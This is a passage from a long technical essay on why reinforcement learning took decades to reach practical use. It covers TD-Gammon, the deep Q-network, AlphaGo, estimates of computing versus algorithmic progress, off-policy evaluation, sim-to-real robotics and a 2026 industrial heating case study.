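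After 100,000 rounds, this crude method produced a network that won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but "was not essential for its success".

They gave several reasons why backgammon suits self-play:

- A program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. In their tests, networks that trained against a fixed opponent ended up weaker.
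- The dice lead the program into positions it would not otherwise choose. In chess, it might play much the same game over and over.
- Even random play eventually produces a winner, so an untrained network still gets a result to learn from.
- A few lucky rolls can reverse the game until late on, so a weak player sometimes beats a strong one. In Monopoly, an early lead tends to grow.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the co-evolved network was much weaker than his. His 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the co-evolution experiment, his network won only 41% of its games. Its weights stayed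 so small that it behaved like a linear formula, which suggested that it had learned no useful combinations of features.

Tesauro's figures show that temporal-difference learning made the program much stronger. Pollack and Blair's account of backgammon explains why the same approach disappointed elsewhere. Attempts to repeat the result in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers came to believe that the approach worked only in backgammon. There were exceptions, such as a chess program from 2000 that Baxter and Bartlett counted among the field's "remarkable empirical successes".

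Most researchers responded to the failures and counterexamples by going back to linear formulas. Others, including Baxter and Bartlett, worked on policy gradients. Both approaches had better mathematical guarantees, but with linear formulas, people still had to design the features.

### The deep Q-network

By 2012, deep networks trained on labelled examples had made great progress in recognising images and speech. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind tested whether such a network could also learn from rewards. They used seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Their program received only the screen image, the score, the list of possible actions and a signal when a game ended.

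To detect movement, the network took the last four images as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its first two layers were convolutional, which means they slid small filters across the image, so a filter that detected a ball in one corner also detected it everywhere else. A layer of 256 units combined the results, and the network produced one Q value for each joystick action. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the square of the ordinary Q-learning error.

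The most important addition was experience replay. The program stored recent steps in a memory covering a million frames, and after each action it trained on 32 steps drawn at random from this memory. Mnih and colleagues listed three benefits. The network could learn from each step many times. It no longer trained on runs of nearly identical images, which are inefficient to learn from. Its training data also changed less abruptly. Suppose the network rates moving left as the best action. Without replay, nearly all its new data come from the left side of the screen, and if it switches to rating right as best, the data switch too. This feedback can trap the network in a poor policy or make its weights diverge. Replay reduces this risk by mixing data from many past versions of the policy.

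They also counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This let them use the same step size for games with very different scores, but the program could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

In 2015 DeepMind published a larger version with a second technique, the target network. This is an older copy of the network, used to compute the Q values in the target. The program replaces this copy with the current network only at long intervals, whereas in ordinary Q-learning every update can also shift the target.

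In the example with states A and B, if the copy stays at w = 10, the target for A stays at 20, so w rises to 20 and stops. When the program refreshes the copy, the target becomes 40 and w starts rising again. A target network therefore slows the growth but does not stop it. Replay can supply the missing correction, because a memory of the agent's recent play also contains what happened after B. But the stored steps come from older policies, so the learning has to be off-policy. The deep Q-network worked even though it contains all three elements of the deadly triad.

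The 2013 version used the same network and settings for every game, and beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version played 49 games and trained on 200 million frames of each, about 39 days of continuous play. It reached at least 75% of a human player's score in 29 of them. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) improved it by replaying some memories more often than others, which beat uniform replay on 41 of the 49 games.

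### Could hand-made features have done the job?

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues asked how much of this success depended on learning the features. They used Sarsa(λ) with a linear formula, both of which are in the 1998 textbook, and built a fixed set of features for all the games.

Earlier researchers had divided the screen into tiles and recorded which colours appeared in each. Liang and colleagues added three ideas built into the design of the deep Q-network. They first recorded relative positions, such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". They then compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier to capture movement. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs as a rough way of detecting objects.

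In Pong, a simple form of table tennis played to 21, a program using the earlier features had lost by about 19 points on average. With the same amount of training, a program using relative positions won by 5. More training raised the margin to 11, adding movement raised it to 19, and adding blobs raised it to 20. The final set had almost 115 million possible features, although most of them never occurred.

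| | Games with at least 75% of the human score, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, one run | 29 |
| Hand-made features, middle of 24 runs | 20 |
| Hand-made features, best of 24 runs | 34 |

The linear program's middle run scored higher than the deep Q-network in 21 of the 49 games. Liang and colleagues judged their method "competitive" but probably slightly worse overall. They could not compare the two properly because DeepMind had reported only one run per game. DeepMind had also tested the network every 4 million frames and reported the best version, which hides any later collapse. In one game, the linear program sometimes improved steadily for a long time and then suddenly got much worse.

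These results are strong evidence that the deep Q-network did not need to discover subtle features of each game, but weaker evidence that people could have done without the network. Liang and colleagues knew which ideas to add because they had studied its design, and their features suit the simple graphics of old video games. A company with a different problem would have had to design new features by hand, and learned features are useful mainly because they save that work.

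But some business problems don't need learned features. A linear formula was enough for the phone channels, and Yahoo's news program and New York's tax system were both running before 2013. Such projects took more work without learned features, but they were still possible.

### Could learning work without replay?

The textbook's main algorithms learn from each step as it happens and then discard it. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested whether deep networks can learn this way. The tests in the 2026 revision used 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk.

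Researchers removed the memory from the deep Q-network and two other modern methods, so that each could learn only from the latest step, and also tried the original Q-learning and actor-critic methods with deep networks. They tested 30 combinations of settings and chose the best for each task, but typical performance was still close to random play. Adding a small memory did not help much either. A researcher in 2000 who simply attached a deep network to the textbook's algorithms would probably have failed too.

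Elsayed and colleagues then made three kinds of changes. They rescaled the inputs and rewards using running averages, so that a game with large scores did not produce huge updates. They kept the signals inside the network within a steady range and started with most of its connections at zero, so that learning about one situation disturbed others less. They also limited the size of each update. If u is the change that the learning rule proposes for a weight, the program keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent change:

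v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α u/v

The constant β is slightly below 1, so old peaks in v fade. No weight can move by more than α in one step. Suppose the proposed changes are usually about 2 and α is 0.01. If a change of 50 arrives, v jumps to 50 and the weight moves by only 0.01. If v had stayed at 2, the weight would have moved by 0.25. Replay gives similar protection by averaging each unusual step with many others.

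With these changes and the old eligibility traces, each algorithm worked on most of the tasks with a single group of settings, and often performed as well as methods with a replay memory. Gautham Vasan and colleagues also trained deep networks without replay in 2024, using a policy gradient method. Replay is therefore not the only way to make deep networks stable.

It is less clear which changes matter most. Elsayed and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that the answer depended on the task. In the racing game Enduro, removing any change other than the limit on updates made little difference. In Frostbite, removing any of several changes badly damaged the results. A researcher who tried one fix at a time on a single problem could easily have missed the combination.

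Replay can also be a drawback when the world changes. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and low grip every 2 million steps. The version without replay recovered after every switch, but the performance of a standard method that stored a million steps for replay collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old data probably caused some of the initial failure, but it cannot explain why the method still failed after new data had filled the memory.

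### Were the fixes within reach in 2000?

Most of the ingredients were already in print by then, or were simple variations on things that were:

| Ingredient | Published | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility traces | 1983 | Learning without replay |
| Q-learning | 1989 | Both |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | Both |
| Experience replay | 1992 | Deep Q-network |
| Dividing updates by a fading maximum | 2012 | Learning without replay |
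| Target network | 2015 | Deep Q-network |
| Layer normalisation, which steadies signals inside a network | 2016 | Learning without replay |

Long-Ji Lin, who introduced experience replay in 1992, had even combined it with Q-learning and a small neural network. Mnih and colleagues cited this work and said the difference was that Lin started from a short description of the state instead of raw images. The 1998 textbook also described similar methods, Dyna and prioritized sweeping, which reuse stored steps in much the same way as replay and prioritized replay.

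The later ingredients need no advanced mathematics. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a set of numbers and divides by their spread. A target network is just a saved copy of the network. In 2005, Martin Riedmiller, who later co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, published a related method called neural fitted Q-learning. It held the targets fixed while the network learned them, but it went through the whole dataset at every round, which became too slow as the data grew.

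A small demonstration would probably have been possible in 2000. Elsayed and colleagues trained their program to play a simplified Pong from 32-by-32-pixel images on a microcontroller with a 240 MHz processor and 512 kilobytes of memory. Desktop computers had reached that speed by 1998 and had far more memory. The program's win rate rose from about 45% to about 97% over 500,000 steps.

Slow computers made it hard to show that a method worked on dozens of games. Liang and colleagues found that the deep Q-network processed about 20 frames per second on an ordinary 2015 desktop processor. At that speed, training on one game for 200 million frames takes about 116 days. A graphics processor, which performs many simple calculations at once, reduced this to about a week. In 2000, a researcher could have thought of replay, frozen targets and limited updates, but would have had to wait years to see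 whether one combination of them worked on one game.

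## How much of the delay does computing power explain?

Computing power explains much of the wait for a program that could beat professional Go players, and some of the wait for deep networks that learn from rewards. It explains very little of the delay in adopting reinforcement learning for elevators, because a 1990s workstation could train a good dispatcher in four days.

### The bitter lesson

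The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation work best in the end, "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay the same, so they improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress levels off and the added knowledge makes the programs harder to scale up. Eventually someone gets better results with a simpler method and far more computation.

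Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

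If Sutton is right, a lack of computing power explains the delay. The textbook taught general learning methods, which were of little use on the computers of 1998 but became more useful every year as computers improved. Researchers relied on hand-made features because their computers were not yet powerful enough for a program to find its own.

But Sutton's examples are research problems in which people could easily see which program did better, and none of them involves a company deciding whether to install a system. He also wrote that success came when computation was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", so a fast computer was not enough. The vision networks he praised still have convolution built in by people. A year earlier, he and Barto wrote in the preface to the second edition that theory and algorithms were driving forces too.

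### AlphaGo

Go is the best evidence for Sutton's argument. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages.

First, a policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict experts' moves, and got 57% of the moves right. It then played against earlier versions of itself and improved through REINFORCE, the policy gradient method from 1992. After 1.28 million games, it beat the version trained only on experts' moves more than 80% of the time. Finally, a value network learned to predict the winner from a position.

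The last stage shows why Go needed so much computing. When the value network trained on complete human games, it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on games it hadn't. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a whole game provides little more information than a single position. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games and used one position from each. The errors on seen and unseen positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

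The three stages ran on 50 graphics processors for three weeks, one day and one week. A single processor would have needed about four years, not counting the time to generate the 30 million games. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, so it grew about 360-fold between 1998 and 2015. If speed rose in proportion, one chip from 1998 would have needed about 1,400 years. This estimate is rough, but it puts the project far beyond the reach of a university laboratory of the time.

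During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that explores promising lines of play and averages the results. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network evaluated the positions they led to. A version running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

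### Learning Go without human games

A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one that produces both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. In each position, a tree search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and produces better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the result z is 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

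(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result. If the network estimated 0.6 and the player won, for example, this term is 0.16. The second term makes the network's own choices more like those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. This is policy iteration, applied only to positions that come up in play.

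The program played 4.9 million games in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

| Version | Learned from | Chips used in play | Rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
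| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. A lead of 200 rating points means winning about 75% of games.

The table counts only the chips used in play, and training took far more, so the falling number of chips doesn't show that computing power had stopped mattering. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so 4.9 million games of 150 moves add up to roughly nine years of play. To fit them into three days, DeepMind had to run more than 1,100 games at a time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the next program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones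 to train the networks.

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used only about three times as many games as TD-Gammon, which had trained on up to 1.5 million, but it did far more calculation per game. It ran 1,600 simulations for every move, each using a deep network, for a total of more than a trillion simulations in three days. Search also mattered greatly in play. Without it, the fully trained network had a rating of only 3,055.

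Algorithms made a large difference too. Silver and his coauthors trained four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 rating points. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited the change of algorithm with making the system "much more powerful and efficient".

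AlphaZero also beat the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. It did not necessarily use less computing, because a deep network takes far longer to evaluate a position than a conventional chess formula, and much of AlphaZero's computing took place in training, before the match.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as a demonstration of a decades-old idea. Earlier Go programs had already tried it. NeuroGo used temporal-difference learning with a neural network designed around Go concepts, and RLGO used it with a linear formula covering every pattern of stones on a 3-by-3 square. Both reached only a weak amateur level. A researcher in 2000 would have lacked the computers for AlphaGo Zero, as well as its tree search method and residual networks,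 which came out in 2006 and 2016.

### Did neural networks have the wrong computers?

The type of hardware matters as well as the total amount of computing power, because a computer can be fast at some calculations and slow at others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. A good idea can look like a failure if the hardware it needs doesn't exist yet.

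Her main example is deep neural networks. Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation date from 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Hooker blames much of this gap on ordinary processors, which carry out instructions largely one after another and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly use many simple multiplications that do not depend on each other, so they are well suited to graphics processors, which were originally built for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

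Companies built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that they soon caught up with any special design. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years.

Her argument fits the deep Q-network well, since a graphics processor cut its training on each game from months to about a week, but it fits the rest of the textbook poorly. A program that uses tile coding with ten grids changes only ten weights per step, which an ordinary processor can do easily. The linear formula for phone channels and the small elevator network also ran well on the machines of the time. If suitable hardware had been enough, these methods should have spread in the 1990s.

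Hooker herself points out that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on language research, argues that researchers also help determine which hardware companies build, because useful software creates a market for the hardware that runs it. Google, for example, designed its TPUs for networks that already had commercial uses. The lack of suitable chips in the 1990s therefore resulted partly from low demand.

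### What would a faster computer have changed?

Sutton and Barto used the elevator problem to show why dynamic programming was hopeless. They wrote that one sweep through the states would take "over 1000 years" even at one state per microsecond. The problem has about 10²² states, so at that rate a sweep would actually take about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 317 million years.

Four days of Q-learning at 100 million instructions a second is about 3.5 × 10¹³ instructions. The table shows how faster computers would affect each method.

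| Task | At 1990s speed | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep for the elevators | 317 million years | 3.2 million years | 317 years |
| One sweep for backgammon, with 10²⁰ states | 3.2 million years | 32,000 years | 3.2 years |
| Q-learning for the elevators | 4 days | 58 minutes | 0.35 seconds |

A hundredfold increase in speed, to ten billion instructions a second, cuts Q-learning's running time to about an hour, but dynamic programming is still impractical. One sweep through the phone network's 70⁴⁹ configurations, at one microsecond each, would take about 10⁷⁷ years, so no plausible computer could make dynamic programming practical there.

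Q-learning needs so much less computation because it skips nearly all the states. The four elevators trained for 60,000 simulated hours. Even if each had made a decision every second, far more often than it did, together they would have made fewer than a billion decisions, or less than one for every ten trillion states. The network had to estimate the rest from similar situations. Most of the reduction in computation therefore came from an algorithm that learned from samples and a formula that generalized, both available in 1996.

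Running the finished system also took little computing power. The small network needed about 1,000 multiplications per decision, which the same workstation could do in well under a millisecond. Elevator manufacturers could have afforded both to train the system and to run it, so computing power cannot explain why none of them tried it.

Limited computing power may have slowed the research, though, because Crites and Barto had to find their inputs by experiment. A hundred full training runs, one after another, take more than a year at four days each, but only about four days at an hour each. Faster experiments would have made it easier to adapt the method to another building or another industry.

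Faster computers would also have helped the competing methods. One objection to the research dispatcher that nearly matched Q-learning was that it needed too much computing during operation, and this objection weakens as processors get faster.

### How much credit do algorithms deserve?

Several recent studies estimate how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms. They measure an algorithmic improvement by how much computing it saves. A new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain. The studies cover image recognition and language models, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

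*GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of automation, collects three earlier estimates. Hernandez and Brown found that effective computing, which counts savings from better algorithms as extra computing power, doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about 9 months, with more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues found that the computing language models needed for a given performance halved every 8 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports faster gains, of fivefold and fourfold a year, for two families of Meta's language models.

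*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The shares below assume that this rate applied throughout. They are on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain counts the same whether it comes from computers or algorithms.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share of progress |
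|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 27% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 40% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 50–53% |

By these figures, computing power accounts for between half and three quarters of the progress. The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. For one of the two model families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1, which means no progress, to 10.

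Gundlach and colleagues also found a problem with dividing the credit in this way. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the source of that gain, Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

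The advantage grew with scale, however. At a more demanding level of performance, the modern network was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain from algorithms of 3,360-fold. A factor of 352 came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. With a small computing budget, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

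The value of an algorithm can depend on the computer that runs it, so the contributions of algorithms and computing power cannot be fully separated. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a major improvement may look modest in a small test, which makes it hard to recognise without a large computer. Something similar may have happened to deep reinforcement learning around 2000, but it did not happen to the elevator dispatcher, which did well in tests on the computers of its day.

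The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain. It depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights). A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The figure is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists data as a third driver of progress alongside computing and algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

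## Were data, simulators and reward signals missing?

A shortage of data, simulators and clear rewards explains much of the delay in robotics, heavy industry and health care, and part of that shortage remains in 2026. The shortage does not explain the delay for elevators or phone networks, because researchers had working simulators of both in the 1990s. Games had what a learner needs, which is unlimited practice, harmless mistakes and a score.

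### What a log of past decisions leaves out

A labelled photograph of a cat is useful to any program that learns to recognise cats. In reinforcement learning, however, the learner's own actions produce the data, so records made under one policy may be of little use for judging another. A delivery firm's records, for example, show how long its drivers took on the roads they chose, but not how long other roads would have taken. Wissner-Gross's suggestion that datasets hold AI back needs qualifying for reinforcement learning, because even a huge dataset can lack the actions that a different policy would take.

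Suppose the newcomer has kept a diary of 100 trips to work. Each morning she chose at random, with a 90% chance of cycling and a 10% chance of taking the tram, and she ended up with 90 bicycle trips and 10 tram trips. She now wants to know how she would do if she took the tram 90% of the time. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded return by the ratio that YouTube's recommender used, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. A bicycle trip gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and a tram trip gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the operator cancelled two of the ten trams, the estimate is

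(90 × 1/9 × −25 + 8 × 9 × −17 + 2 × 9 × −45) / 100 = −22.84

which is exactly right. But if the operator happened to cancel three of the ten, the estimate drops to −25.36, and the new policy looks worse than cycling every day. With a 20% cancellation rate, three or more cancellations in ten trips happen about a third of the time. The diary has 100 entries, but the answer depends almost entirely on ten of them.

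The problem gets much worse when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. Suppose each record contains ten decisions, and the new policy picks a particular action 90% of the time. It then picks that action all ten times in about 35% of cases. If the old policy picked it half the time, one record in 1,024 contains that sequence, with a weight of 357. If the old policy picked it only 10% of the time, one record in ten billion contains it, with a weight of about 3.5 billion. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) warns that evaluation gets harder as the two policies, and the situations they lead to, become more different.

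An alternative is to fit a model of the environment to the log and test the new policy in the model. "Doubly robust" methods combine this with importance weights and give the right answer, with enough data, if either part is correct. None of these methods can supply evidence about an action that the old policy never took, because the weight would require dividing by zero and the model's prediction would be a guess.

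Learning a new policy from a log is riskier still. Q-learning looks for the action with the highest estimate, and a neural network can badly overestimate an action nobody has tried. A learner that can act soon discovers the mistake by trying the action, but one that has only the log cannot. The usual remedy, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is either to use deliberately low estimates for rarely tried actions or to stay close to the policy that produced the log.

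In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested both approaches on four simulated control tasks. Their logs came from policies that performed about 75% as well as fully trained ones. The logs contained roughly four times as many episodes as an algorithm needs when it can choose its own actions. D4PG, a leading actor-critic algorithm, learned nothing useful from them on any task. A cautious method, which imitates the logged actions it estimates to be better than average, did reasonably well on a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot but failed on a humanoid and a pole on a cart.

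Yahoo's log avoided these problems because the site picked articles at random and each visit involved only one decision. With 16 articles, no weight could exceed 16. Few companies are willing to choose actions at random for long, and a factory cannot do so safely.

### What a simulator supplies

With a simulator, a learner can try any action and see the result. It can restart at will, practise faster than real time and fail without damage. A simulator can also provide measurements that a real system can't, such as the waiting times used to calculate the elevator penalty. Simulation can work for enormous problems too. Barto points out that averaging simulated games to estimate how well a fixed strategy does takes the same amount of work however many states are possible, as long as the games are equally long.

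Games have perfect simulators because their rules are complete. A backgammon program that practises with simulated dice is playing real backgammon, so what it learns still applies against a human opponent. No complete set of rules describes a factory, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there is "rarely a good simulator" for real systems. They considered the cooling plant of a data centre too complex to model properly. For a robot arm that assembles arbitrary objects, engineers would need a new model for every object. An owner also usually has only one plant, so the learner can't collect experience from many copies.

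For a long time, researchers also lacked shared simulators. Each project of the 1990s had its own, which made results hard to compare. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave programs a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and DeepMind's deep Q-network became its best-known success. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) collected several kinds of earlier test problems in one software package and added public scoreboards. A Gym environment mainly has to offer one command that starts an episode and another that carries out an action and returns the next observation and the reward. Anyone who wrote a new simulator in this form could use it with existing learning programs. According to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes Gym's maintained successor, the interface became the standard in the field.

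These collections made research faster, but results on the same games were not always fairly comparable. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers were evaluating their programs on the Atari games in many different ways. The collections also did little for a company without its own simulator, because a standard interface does not include a model of a particular factory.

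### From simulated robots to real ones

In robotics, a good simulator can make training practical. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable walk, which would take months of continuous operation on a physical robot. The robot would also wear out, and someone would have to stand it up after every fall. Nearly all researchers in this area therefore train in simulation first.

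The large gain in speed came from running thousands of simulated robots at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how Isaac Gym put both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. If 8,192 simulated robots run in parallel at normal speed, they collect more than two hours of experience every second.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoid robots on a single gaming graphics card. Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, they used domain randomization, which means varying the simulated world so that the policy can't depend on its details. They varied the robot's mass, the friction of the floor and the delay before an action took effect. They also pushed the simulated robot, as often as every one to three seconds in the hardest setting. The policies worked on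 the real robots. With four larger graphics cards, they also trained a real humanoid to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes.

The amount of variation in the simulated training environments matters a great deal. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with either 128 or 8,192 randomized environments. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 environments was less stable and earned much less reward.

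Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects. In the same study, a robot arm trained in simulation found a cube and reached for it, but often failed to grasp and lift it because the simulator did not capture the contact between gripper and cube. The arm succeeded almost every time after about ten more minutes of learning on the real hardware. A race car parked correctly in simulation but often overshot in reality.

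But simply continuing the training on the real machine usually failed. The critic had learned its values in the simulator, so it overestimated the value of some actions on the real robot. The actor then chose those actions more often, which led to situations where the critic's estimates were even less reliable. As and colleagues slowed this cycle by updating the critic 20 times for each actor update and giving the actor a smaller step size. With equally frequent updates and a shared step size, none of the three robots improved. The team's analysis builds on Konda and Tsitsiklis's two-speed actor-critic methods.

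Some robots can now learn a task largely on real hardware. *Physical AI* reports that the SERL system learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. It needed automatic rewards and a way to return to the starting position without help. The robots used by As and colleagues still needed people to reset them after every episode.

### Nine obstacles, measured

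In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges that separate real systems from research problems. A year later, the team, now larger, built versions of eight of these challenges into simulated tasks and measured the effect on two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

| Challenge | What the 2020 experiments found |
|---|---|
| Learning from few trials on the real system | DMPO lost almost ten times as much reward as D4PG before its performance settled |
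| Delays | Late observations and actions did harm quickly; late rewards mattered little below about 100 steps, except for the humanoid |
| Many variables and actions | Adding irrelevant variables slowed learning at most |
| Safety limits | Learners that ignored the limits broke them more often as the limits got tighter |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Changes to the robot or its surroundings often made a trained policy fail completely |
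| Conflicting or unclear goals | Too much weight on safety quickly ruined performance on the task |
| Decisions in real time | Having to repeat each action for several steps lowered scores, least for the stable four-legged robot |
| Learning from logs | D4PG failed on all four tasks |
| Explaining decisions to operators | Not tested |

Real systems usually have several of these problems at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore combined most of them, leaving out the safety limits and conflicting goals. At the "easy" level, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. There was slight noise, ten irrelevant variables and a 1% chance that a sensor would stick for one step. D4PG could handle each of these on its own with close to its best performance. Together they had a much larger effect:

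| Task | No challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The humanoid's score fell by 89% at the easy level. DMPO's score fell further, from 788 to 1.3. The algorithms had trained under the difficult conditions, so they had the opportunity to adapt.

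The results are strong evidence that success on a clean benchmark was a poor indicator of readiness for industry in 2020. They are weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because neither algorithm was designed for these conditions. Five years later, Seo and colleagues trained humanoids with delays, changing friction and frequent pushes, and the policies worked on real hardware. The tasks and rewards differed, so the scores can't be compared directly, but training in thousands of varied simulations has overcome several of the nine challenges for walking robots.

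### A heating plant in 2026

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which simulation was less successful. The energy system supplies heat to a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, using a boiler, two units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a tank that stores heat. A good policy would run the two units when electricity is expensive and store the heat for later, which is a natural problem for reinforcement learning.

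The learned controller makes a decision every three minutes. At that rate, ten million decisions on the real plant would take 57 years, so the engineers built a simulator and adjusted it to match measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, its totals for gas and electricity use were within 5% and 6% of the real figures. They then compared the learned controller with the factory's existing rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

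| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
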